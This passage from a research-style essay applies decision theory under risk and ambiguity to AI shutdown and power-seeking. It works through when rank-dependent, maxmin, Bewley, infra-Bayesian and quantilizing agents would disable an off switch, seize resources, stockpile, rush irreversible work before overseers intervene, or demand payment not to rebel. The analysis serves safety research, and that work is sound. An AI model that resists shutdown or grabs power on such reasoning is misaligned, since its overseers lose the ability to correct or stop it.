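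Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book, lists three responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory and argues that people with these preferences have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realize them. In the first choice, taking the risky option means giving up a guaranteed million. In the second, nothing is guaranteed, so there is less reason to protect the minimum. On her view, what someone should do depends on utilities, probabilities, and how much that person decides a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a chance of something better.

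Defenders of the sure-thing principle can reply that only one ticket will be drawn. If it is one of the first eleven, the prizes on the other tickets do not matter, and if it is any other ticket, both options pay the same. Buchak's theory keeps a restricted version of the principle, which applies only when the options rank the states in the same order. This version does not cover the Allais choices, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in the risky option of the first choice but more than they do in the safer option of the second.

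On the usual redescription, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely winning nothing, because it brings regret. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, report evidence against one version of this idea. They gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, whose prizes depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. In both choices, a manager who gambled and lost would have missed the same $25,000 in the same circumstances, so regret about the missed prize should have had the same effect. Yet 53 per cent played safe in the first choice and gambled in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general worry that the axioms may no longer rule anything out if theorists can distinguish outcomes whenever they need to.

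### The gamble case and the protection case

Let utility equal resources, and let r(p) = p². In the gamble case, trying to seize more is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so the agent keeps its 40 units. In the protection case, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.65² × 100 = 42.25, so the agent disables the switch and takes the certain 60. A risk-neutral agent would make the opposite choice in each case.

The CARA agent with α = 0.02 makes the same choices, and its thresholds are close. The rank-dependent agent tries to seize more only if the chance of success is above about 0.63, compared with 0.64 for the CARA agent. It disables the switch if the chance of shutdown is above about 0.23, compared with 0.19.

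A milder convex risk function does not make the agent safe in both cases. The agent keeps its 40 units only if r(0.5) is at most 0.4. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so r(0.65) can then be at most 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth at most 58 units, less than the 60 from disabling it. Diminishing returns led to the same result.

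Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a rival theory by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson, in which an outcome's weight depends on how good it is instead of on its rank. Their example of a weighting function gives a payoff of x the weight 1/(1 + ⁴√x). With this function, seizing more is worth about 19 and leaving the switch alone about 31, so this agent makes the same two choices. It always gives a mixture of two prospects a value between theirs, and that value rises as the better prospect's share grows, so it also satisfies monotonicity, unlike a rank-dependent agent that reduces compound lotteries. Thornley's first theorem on shutdown can therefore apply to a cautious agent that violates independence, even if it reduces compound lotteries.

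### What differs from a curved utility function

The two kinds of caution lead to different choices when the prize is large. A CARA agent with α = 0.02 prefers 40 certain units to a coin flip for any prize, however large. A rank-dependent agent that gives success a weight of 0.25, and whose utility equals its resources, takes the coin flip once the prize exceeds 160 units, since 0.25 × 160 = 40. Its utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize makes up for any fixed positive weight on success, however small.

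Rank-dependence alone only slightly reduces the payment an AI demands to cooperate. In Forethought's example, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of rebelling successfully and a 51 per cent chance of being paid if it cooperates. A risk-neutral AI demands about 98 per cent of the prize. With r(p) = p², the AI demands 0.25/0.2601, or about 96 per cent, because the risk function reduces the weight on the payment almost as much as the weight on the prize. If the AI also has a CARA utility function with α = 0.01, the necessary payment is about $325, compared with $393 for CARA alone, so nearly all of the saving comes from the limit on utility.

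At small stakes, the rank-dependent agent is instead the more cautious one. A CARA agent is almost risk-neutral about small enough sums, but a rank-dependent agent with linear utility applies the same discount at every scale. With r(p) = p², it refuses a coin flip unless the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, whether the loss is $1 or $1 million. The agent avoids the absurd consequence that Rabin derived for expected utility maximizers, because it still accepts a coin flip with a possible loss of $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000. However, an assistant with this attitude would also turn down many harmless small bets.

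Unrelated risks can also change a rank-dependent agent's choices by changing the ranks of its outcomes, whereas a CARA agent ignores them. Suppose the agent in the gamble case also has a separate project that will yield 0, 1,000 or 2,000 units, with equal chances. Keeping its 40 units is now worth about 595.6 in total, and trying to seize more is worth about 597.2, so it tries to seize more. If the project has five equally likely results, from 0 to 4,000 in steps of 1,000, the agent also leaves the switch alone in the protection case. Large independent uncertainties thus push the agent towards the risk-neutral choices. Tests that offer an AI one isolated gamble at a time could miss this effect.

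### Attempts at long odds

A convex risk function makes unlikely attempts to gain power unattractive, because it shrinks small chances of success the most. People often give small chances extra weight instead. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student valued a 1 per cent chance of $200 at $10, five times its expected value, but valued a 99 per cent chance of $200 at only $188.

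They described these attitudes with an inverted S-shaped weighting function, which is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, the median estimate of γ was 0.61, which gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of about 0.055. They found that the formula fits well only between 5 and 95 per cent, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. But the students' median valuation of a 1 per cent chance of $200 was $10, which implies a similar weight if the value of money is roughly linear.

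Suppose an agent has 40 units and could risk them all for a 1 per cent chance of 3,000. The attempt is worth 30 units to a risk-neutral expected utility maximizer and 0.3 to an agent with r(p) = p², so both keep what they have. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting, it is worth about 166, and the agent makes the attempt. The table also gives the most that each agent would give up, out of 100 units, to remove a 1 per cent chance of a shutdown that would leave it with nothing:

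| Agent (utility equal to resources) | Weight on a 1% chance of success | Prize needed to risk 40 units | Most it would give up to remove a 1% chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.01 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 0.0001 | 400,000 | 2 |
| Inverted S-shaped weighting | 0.055 | About 720 | About 9 |

An agent with the inverted S-shape is therefore more inclined than the risk-neutral agent to attempt a seizure of power that is unlikely to succeed and to protect itself against an unlikely shutdown. It also makes both choices at the original odds. It values trying to seize more at about 42 and keeping what it has at 40, and it values disabling the switch at 60 and leaving it alone at about 50.

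Tversky and Kahneman's full theory makes the agent more reluctant to gamble, because it measures gains and losses from a reference point and weights a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. If the agent treats its 40 units as something it could lose, it takes the 1 per cent chance only when the prize is at least about 2,600, which is still well below the 4,000 that a risk-neutral agent requires.

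An upper limit on utility would greatly reduce the danger. Suppose an AI has a CARA utility function with α = 0.01 and thinks that a rebellion has a 1 per cent chance of success and that the humans have a 51 per cent chance of paying it as promised. The payment needed to stop it from rebelling is about $2 if it weights probabilities normally and about $14 if it uses the inverted S-shaped weighting, however large the prize for a successful rebellion.

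### Giving agents their users' attitudes to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's goals and the relevant probabilities. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the better place. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where she is sure of a table. An assistant that always maximized the expected value of the meal would serve Kate badly. Her caution is common. In the experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that they cite, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes and conditions.

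They compare two ways to build these agents. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developers set or tightly constrain. Which is better depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a very risky bet and wins. If the client is cautious only as a way to get money, the client has lost nothing of value. If the client also cares about not taking such risks, the adviser has acted against the client's values despite the profit, and a proxy agent looks better.

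When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak's work suggests they should err towards caution. She argues that someone deciding for another person should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, unless they know otherwise. For instance, a carpool driver with broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this overlooks the harm of missed gains, such as the income a client loses when a financial planner is too cautious.

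In the end, they favour off-the-shelf tools. They suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and matching them to one of a few ready-made profiles. The agent could then adjust to the user within one domain, such as travel, without applying what it learns there to other domains. One reason for this approach is that some users are reckless, and developers may share responsibility for what a reckless agent does. Another is that a person's attitude to risk is hard to measure precisely, because different methods give inconsistent results and hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly.

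Their proposal concerns ordinary tasks, but the test cases suggest how it would affect power-seeking. Compared with a risk-neutral tool, a proxy for a cautious user would be less likely to gamble the user's resources on seizing more, but would have a stronger reason to stop someone else, such as the developer, from switching off the user's project. A faithful proxy has no such reason if the user holds the switch and wants the agent to stop. A default towards caution strengthens the reason to resist shutdown by others, and so does a guardrail that only excludes reckless attitudes. With the numbers in the two cases, no convex risk function prevents both the seizure and the disabling of the switch, so developers would have to restrict the agent's actions as well as its attitude to risk.

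Copying people's attitudes closely would bring a further problem, because those attitudes depend on how a choice is framed. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people tended to avoid risk when they had a good chance of gaining and to seek it when they had a good chance of losing. Suppose an agent whose attitudes match the experiment's median estimates faces the protection case. If it counts from zero, it compares a certain gain of 60 with a 65 per cent chance of gaining 100, and it disables the switch. If it regards the full 100 units as already its own, it compares a certain loss of 40 with a 35 per cent chance of losing 100, and it leaves the switch alone. Both descriptions involve the same final resources and probabilities.

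An agent with exactly its user's attitude to bad outcomes might still behave differently if its circumstances differ. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that can be forced to stop when their resources run out, and argue that this creates implicit trade-offs that change rational behaviour. An AI that stops when its budget runs out may therefore guard that budget in ways that its user, who can carry on without it, would not choose.

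## Agents with a range of probabilities

A rank-dependent agent needs to know how likely each outcome is before it can weight the outcomes. An AI system may have too little evidence to know this. For example, it may never have seen its operators switch anything off and may not know what would lead them to do so. Many decision theorists think that an agent in this position can reasonably hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

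### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn contains ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays 1 or 0 depending on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected payoff |
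|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. An expected utility maximizer would have the first preference only if it thought red was more likely than blue, and the second only if it thought blue was more likely than red. A rank-dependent agent with a single probability function can't have both preferences either, because it never prefers a smaller chance of the same prize. Ambiguity aversion is therefore separate from both kinds of risk aversion. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, an ambiguity-averse agent objects to a wide spread of outcomes only when it doesn't know the probabilities.

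A set of probability functions can represent these preferences. Every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue a probability between 0 and 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. The agent has to keep the whole set. If it kept only the separate ranges for blue and yellow, it would lose the information that the two always add up to 2/3, and bet IV would look ambiguous too.

Some experiments have found ambiguity-averse preferences less often than the textbooks suggest. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain such preferences as a habit carried over from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. This suspicion would be reasonable for an agent under human control, since the humans decide whether to use the off switch.

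### Judging each option by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility in 1989. If P is the agent's set of probability functions, it values an option f at

V(f) = min {E_p[u(f)] : p in P}

which is the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. The axioms keep independence only when the third option in the mixture is equally good in every state. They also require that an agent that is indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow both have a worst case of 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two to take, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

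In the gamble case, trying to seize more has a worst case of 30, so the maxmin agent keeps its 40 units. In the protection case, leaving the switch alone has a worst case of 40, so the agent disables the switch and takes the certain 60. The CARA and risk-avoidant agents made the same choices, but the maxmin agent makes them because it doesn't know the probabilities. With utility equal to resources, it is risk-neutral when probabilities are known. If the humans convinced it that the chance of shutdown was exactly 0.35, leaving the switch alone would be worth 65, more than the certain 60, so it would not disable the switch. It would still decline the gamble. No CARA function or convex risk function could produce both choices.

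Developers can therefore influence a maxmin agent in two ways without changing its preferences. One is to make their own use of the switch predictable, so that no probability of shutdown in the agent's set is above 0.4. The other is to leave the agent unsure whether disabling the switch would work. Suppose disabling it succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and the agent ends with nothing if it fails. The worst-case expected value of disabling the switch is then 30, and the agent leaves it alone. Neither method works if disabling the switch is free and certain to succeed.

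Learning about the overseers may not reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the agent thinks its overseers are either restrained, with a 0.1 chance of shutting it down in any month, or quick to act, with a 0.6 chance. If its probability that they are quick to act ranges from 0 to 1, no number of months without a shutdown will narrow that range, because a probability that starts at 1 stays at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. If the range instead starts at 0 to 0.9, three months without a shutdown lower the highest chance of shutdown to about 0.32, which is low enough for the agent to leave the switch alone. Susanna Rinard concludes from this problem that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) points out that ambiguity aversion can also make an agent refuse free information, which gives a maxmin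 agent a further reason not to listen to people. A later section examines this.

Other models give less weight to the worst case. The α-maxmin model takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utilities, with weight α on the lowest. If α is below 0.6, the agent tries to seize more but leaves the switch alone. Between 0.6 and 0.75, it tries to seize more and also interferes with the switch, both of which its overseers would want to prevent. Above 0.75, it behaves like the maxmin agent.

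The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, assigns a probability to each probability function and applies a curved function to the expected utilities before averaging them. With some curves, the agent keeps its 40 units and leaves the switch alone. For example, if the agent gives equal probability to the two ends of each range and gives each unit of expected utility below 40 four times the weight of a unit above 40, the gamble is worth 35, compared with 40 for keeping what it has. Leaving the switch alone is worth 65, compared with 60 for disabling it. But this curve was chosen to fit the numbers, and the same agent would gamble if it had another 50 units in reserve.

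### Agents that leave the options unranked

An agent can also hold a set of probabilities without judging by the worst case. Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that such an agent prefer one option to another only when the first has the higher expected payoff under every probability function in the set. The gamble's expected payoff ranges from 30 to 70, against a certain 40, and the expected payoff of leaving the switch alone ranges from 40 to 90, against a certain 60. The agent therefore has no preference in either test case. These are preference gaps rather than indifference, since the agent would still have no preference if the certain 40 were raised to 45.

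According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Williamson objects that this kind of incomparability leads to paralysis. The encyclopedia replies that representing such incomparability was one of the reasons for using sets of probabilities. But the agent still has to choose an action, and its preferences don't determine which one.

Bewley's answer is inertia, which means that the agent stays with the status quo unless every probability function favours an alternative. In the gamble case, the status quo is presumably to keep the 40 units, so the agent keeps them. The protection case is harder because it has two plausible status quos. One is that the off switch is in place and working, in which case the agent leaves it alone. The other is that the agent is running, in which case it disables the switch, because only that is sure to keep it running.

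The first description of the status quo gives developers both of the choices they would want, but only when disabling the switch takes between 10 and 60 units. Below 10, an agent that disables the switch ends with more than 90 units, so every probability function favours disabling. Above 60, every function favours leaving the switch alone. Inertia can also work against the developers. Suppose an agent has been running without a switch and is certain to end with 60 units. The humans offer to raise this to 100 if it accepts a switch that they might use. The expected payoff of accepting is again between 40 and 90, so the agent refuses. Bewley's rule doesn't determine which description of the status quo an agent will adopt, so developers would have to instil the right one.

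Two other rules say which options are permissible and leave the choice among them open. Maximality permits an option if no alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability function. E-admissibility permits it only if it has the highest expected utility of all the options under at least one function. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7:

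| Bet | Heads | Tails | Maxmin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | No | No | No |

Bet 5 is the cautious choice, and the only one maxmin permits. It is not E-admissible, because under each function some alternative does better, though no single alternative does better under all of them. An agent that can randomize has a reason to avoid bet 5, since taking bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected value of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

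Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. In the gamble and protection cases, both rules permit either option. They give an agent no reason for or against seizing more or disabling the switch, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks the tie. If developers tell the agent to be cautious when its preferences give no answer, and it takes this to mean comparing worst cases, it becomes a maxmin agent and disables the switch.

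### When ambiguity leads to saving and when it leads to waiting

Both test cases offer a certain amount as one of the options. Agents more often have to decide how much to keep in reserve and when to commit it, and economists have studied how ambiguity affects such decisions. Epstein and Schneider conclude in a review of the field that the maxmin model and expected utility have very different implications for investors' portfolios. Ellsberg's urn illustrates one difference. For a ticket that pays 100 units if the marble is blue, a maxmin agent would pay nothing, and it would not issue one for less than about 67, so it does not trade at any price in between.

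Whether ambiguity makes an agent save more depends on what is ambiguous. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between this year and next, and gets a utility of √w from spending w units in a year. It will receive another 100 units next year unless its funding ends. An expected utility maximizer that assigns a probability of 0.35 to losing its funding saves about 31 units. A maxmin agent whose probabilities for this range from 0.1 to 0.6 saves about 40, because it plans for the highest one.

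Now suppose that no new funding is coming, and that the same probabilities apply to the savings being confiscated. The expected utility maximizer saves about 30 units and the maxmin agent only about 14. An AI therefore has a stronger reason to stockpile if it doubts whether its operators will keep supplying it, and a stronger reason to spend now if it doubts whether it could keep what it saved.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that is considering an investment it can't undo and has a set of probabilities for its future profits. (Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "Knightian".) More risk makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, since the firm can wait and invest only if conditions turn out well, but more ambiguity makes it less valuable, because the firm judges its prospects by the least favourable probabilities.

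A similar effect appears if the agent in the gamble case can spend 10 units to find out whether its attempt to seize more would succeed. It then ends with 90 units if the attempt would succeed and 30 if it would fail. With a chance of success between 0.3 and 0.7, the worst-case expectation of investigating is 48, which is better than keeping 40 or making the attempt at once. If the range widens to 0.1 to 0.9, the worst case falls to 36, and the agent keeps its 40 units.

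Ambiguity about what will happen while an agent waits can also make it act sooner. Suppose an AI can finish a small version of its project today, worth 60 units, or wait for a full version worth 100, which a shutdown might prevent. Using the probabilities from the protection case, the maxmin agent finishes the small version today, while a risk-neutral agent that puts the chance of shutdown at 0.35 waits. If the project can't be undone once finished, ambiguity about what the overseers will do gives the agent a reason to finish before they can intervene.

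### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Some AI researchers have tried to use worst-case reasoning to make agents safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids new kinds of harm, even if its designers can't define them. The agent assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the highest minimum expected reward across those models. If four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, an agent with β = 0.8 considers the first two and an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first three.

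Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

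They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the chance that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero. Their safety theorem covers any event simple enough for the agent's models to detect. If such an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, and it will happen only if the mentor causes it.

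For each event, the proof adds a second world-model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, observations fit both models equally well, so the second never loses probability relative to the true one. If β is high enough to include the second model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. This protection fails with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the zero-reward model.

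This can require extreme pessimism. To keep the bound below 1 per cent when w is one in a million, the agent can ignore at most a hundred-millionth of its total probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. They do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

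A corollary is that, with the same high probability, an unprecedented event can't be instrumentally useful by the agent's worst-case standard. If nobody has seized a data centre in the agent's history, the agent expects no reward from doing so. This removes the reason to pursue new means of gaining power, but familiar ones, such as buying more computing power, can still be useful. The guarantee also no longer applies to an event once it has happened, even if a mentor caused it, for example by disabling the off switch for maintenance.

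Cohen and Hutter do not discuss a first request to shut down, but their proof implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would let the mentor decide whether to obey it. Obeying the request and ignoring it would both be unprecedented, so such an agent would include the zero-reward model for each, and all its options would have a worst-case value of zero.

Ambiguity about the mentor doesn't discourage this agent from deferring, because it judges the mentor by a random draw from its beliefs but judges itself by the worst case. The agent's own value is already the highest worst-case value that any fixed policy can achieve, so a mentor following such a policy could never beat it if the agent judged both by the worst case. The agent would then defer only when its own worst-case value was zero.

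The agent also does not simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But if the mentor would never take an action, and the agent can detect this with its models, the chance that the agent ever takes it approaches zero as β approaches 1. So if the mentor would never disable the off switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably wouldn't either.

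### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, drops the assumption that one of the agent's models is true. The real world contains the agent and other things at least as complex, so no model the agent can compute will describe it completely. A hypothesis is instead a set of probability functions, which can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent can give probabilities to several hypotheses and average over them, but within each one it assumes the worst probability function in the set. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy motivates this rule with a version of Ellsberg's problem, where an agent will pay at most 100 times the lowest probability of winning for a bet that pays 100.

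The theory mainly adds a way of learning to maxmin expected utility. It replaces each probability function μ with a pair (λμ, b), under which a reward function f has the value λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to b the value it would have received in them. Its later choices then stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, which isn't guaranteed for a maxmin agent that updates in the ordinary way.

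Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their first test of ambiguity, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines whose chances of paying out could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, and would have done so even if the first had paid out more often, because past results gave no guarantee about the next step.

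In another test, one machine paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better machine occasionally produced a reward of −1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had such a loss in 4 per cent of runs. An ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly assigned risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent had one in 65 per cent of runs, while a Bayesian agent with the right probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability.

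None of this makes an agent less interested in power, because the theory is about how an agent handles uncertainty and doesn't specify its goals. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis includes the whole range of shutdown probabilities will disable the switch in the protection case, as any maxmin agent does. It has a reason to defer to an overseer if acting without permission might be disastrous in ways it can't assign a probability to, but a reason not to defer if the overseer might be incompetent or an impostor.

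An overseer could reduce the second worry by offering a guarantee. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies problems in which some actions are recommended. For a recommended action, the agent knows only a lower limit on the expected sum of the immediate reward and a score for the state the action leads to. An agent that knew nothing about its other actions would follow the recommendation, however ambiguous the result was above that limit.

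Infra-Bayesian agents also choose whole policies, and their hypotheses can describe a world that responds to the policy. Aryal and colleagues tested this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 units in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing 1 unit. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent. An AI may be in a similar position if its developers examine it before they give it resources. If they can predict accurately enough whether it would accept a shutdown, a policy of accepting may be worth more to it than one of resisting.

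### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit what can go wrong without assigning probabilities to the possible harms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which illustrates the problem using an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that ordinary human traders would choose. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each plan weighted by its base probability.

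No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative cost function can rise by at most the same factor. If human traders would cause a crash once in 10 million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 100,000. This holds even for costs nobody has thought of. Among all ways of choosing plans that respect the 1/q limit, quantilizing has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best plans as much probability as the limit allows.

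The base distribution can also make most goals favour stopping over staying on. In the earlier example, an agent could stop at outcome S or continue to X, Y or Z. If the base distribution gives S a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is more likely to stop than to continue in 18 of the 24 orderings. With q = 0.1, it always takes the best outcome, so it continues in 18.

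A quantilizer's doubts about its overseers affect its behaviour only by changing how it ranks plans, but that effect can be large. Suppose one person in a hundred would disable the off switch in the agent's position, and that the agent trusts its overseers so little that it ranks every plan for disabling the switch at the top. With q = 0.1, it disables the switch 10 per cent of the time, and with q = 0.01, it always does. Designers must therefore set q well above the rate at which people in the base distribution would resist. The agent must also choose whole plans at once. If it quantilizes ten successive steps separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can be up to 10 billion times more likely than under the base distribution.

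Quantilizers can also be judged by their guaranteed performance, as well as by their safety from extreme plans. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), a University of Cambridge notice for a talk on a paper by Ryan Carey, compares quantilizing with the alternatives. Quantilizing has the best guaranteed performance if the human demonstrations are good enough and the agent's measure of success overestimates how well it is doing. If the measure underestimates performance, either imitating people or fully optimizing the measure has a better guarantee. It is also unclear how to produce a quantilizer by training, which one of the proponents of paying risk-averse AIs called an open problem in a 2026 discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

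## When fewer options are better than more

So far, each agent has faced a single choice, but resources and survival are supposed to be useful largely because they keep later options open. This assumes that having more options is never worse than having fewer. That is true of expected utility maximizers under certain conditions, but some of the other agents would pay to have an option removed.

### Why an extra option doesn't hurt an expected utility maximizer

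Suppose an agent will learn which of the states s₁, …, sₙ is actual and then choose from a menu M. An expected utility maximizer values the menu in advance at

V(M) = p₁ max EU(a | s₁) + … + pₙ max EU(a | sₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of state sᵢ and each maximum is taken over the options a in M. If a new option is the best one in some state, it raises that state's maximum. Otherwise the agent ignores it. Either way, V(M) doesn't fall.

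The argument requires the agent to keep the same utility function and to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Having the option must also have no drawbacks, including how others react to it. If humans would shut down any agent that was able to disable its off switch, even an expected utility maximizer would have a reason to give up that ability.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, David Kreps (1979) studied agents that rank menus from which they will later choose one item. An agent has a preference for flexibility if it finds every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. An agent that knew exactly what it would want would value a menu at its best item, so two menus combined would be no better than the better of the two. Kreps allows the combination to be better than both, as it can be for an agent that doesn't know its future tastes. For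 example, an agent that will learn tomorrow whether to make red or blue paperclips has a 50 per cent chance of success if it has one colour of wire, and is sure to succeed if it has both.

This agent judges the outcome by its future tastes. An agent that wants paperclips, and expects its developers to retrain it to want staples, may not. In that case, it would prefer its later self to have no machine for making staples, even a free one. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to agents that prefer commitment in some contingencies.

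### How a rank-dependent agent changes its mind

A rank-dependent agent can disagree with its later self even if nobody changes its goals. Suppose an agent's utility equals its resources and its risk function is r(p) = p/(2 − p), which is convex and so makes the agent cautious. It has a 0.5 chance of reaching a choice between 40 units for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of 56 units. If it doesn't reach the choice, it gets nothing.

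Before it knows whether it will reach the choice, planning to gamble gives it a 0.4 chance of 56, and planning to take the sure option gives it a 0.5 chance of 40:

- Plan to gamble: r(0.4) × 56 = 0.25 × 56 = 14
- Plan to take the sure option: r(0.5) × 40 = 0.333 × 40 = 13.33

If the agent reaches the choice, it values the sure option at 40 and the gamble at r(0.8) × 56 = 0.667 × 56 = 37.33. So it planned to gamble but now prefers the sure 40. A risk-neutral expected utility maximizer would prefer the gamble both beforehand (22.4 to 20) and on reaching the choice (44.8 to 40).

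The reversal happens because the agent attaches special importance to certainty. On arrival, gambling gives up a certainty and reduces the weight on success from 1 to 0.667, a loss of a third. Beforehand, neither plan is certain to yield anything, and gambling reduces the weight from 0.333 to 0.25, a loss of only a quarter. The agent would give up as much as 14 − 13.33 = 0.67 units to remove the sure option in advance.

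The risk function r(p) = p² doesn't produce this reversal, because r(0.5 × 0.8) = r(0.5) × r(0.8), but it does produce one in the Allais choices. Suppose the agent will receive $1 million if the winning ticket is numbered 12 to 100. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, the agent will learn this and choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If $5 million is worth twice as much to the agent as $1 million, it plans to take the certain million but gambles once it learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven.

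Both reversals involve an agent that multiplies the probabilities across the stages of a lottery. An agent that evaluates the lottery one stage at a time would value the two plans in the first example at r(0.5) × 40 = 13.33 and r(0.5) × 37.33 = 12.44, so it prefers the sure option throughout and would not pay to remove it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Decision theorists distinguish three ways for an agent to deal with changes in its preferences. The economist Gianna Lotito illustrates them in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* with Peter Hammond's example of a potential addict. This person's first choice is to take a drug for a while and stop before it does any harm, their second is never to take it, and their last is to become addicted. But once they start, they will come to prefer continuing over stopping.

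- A naive agent ignores the coming change. It starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted.
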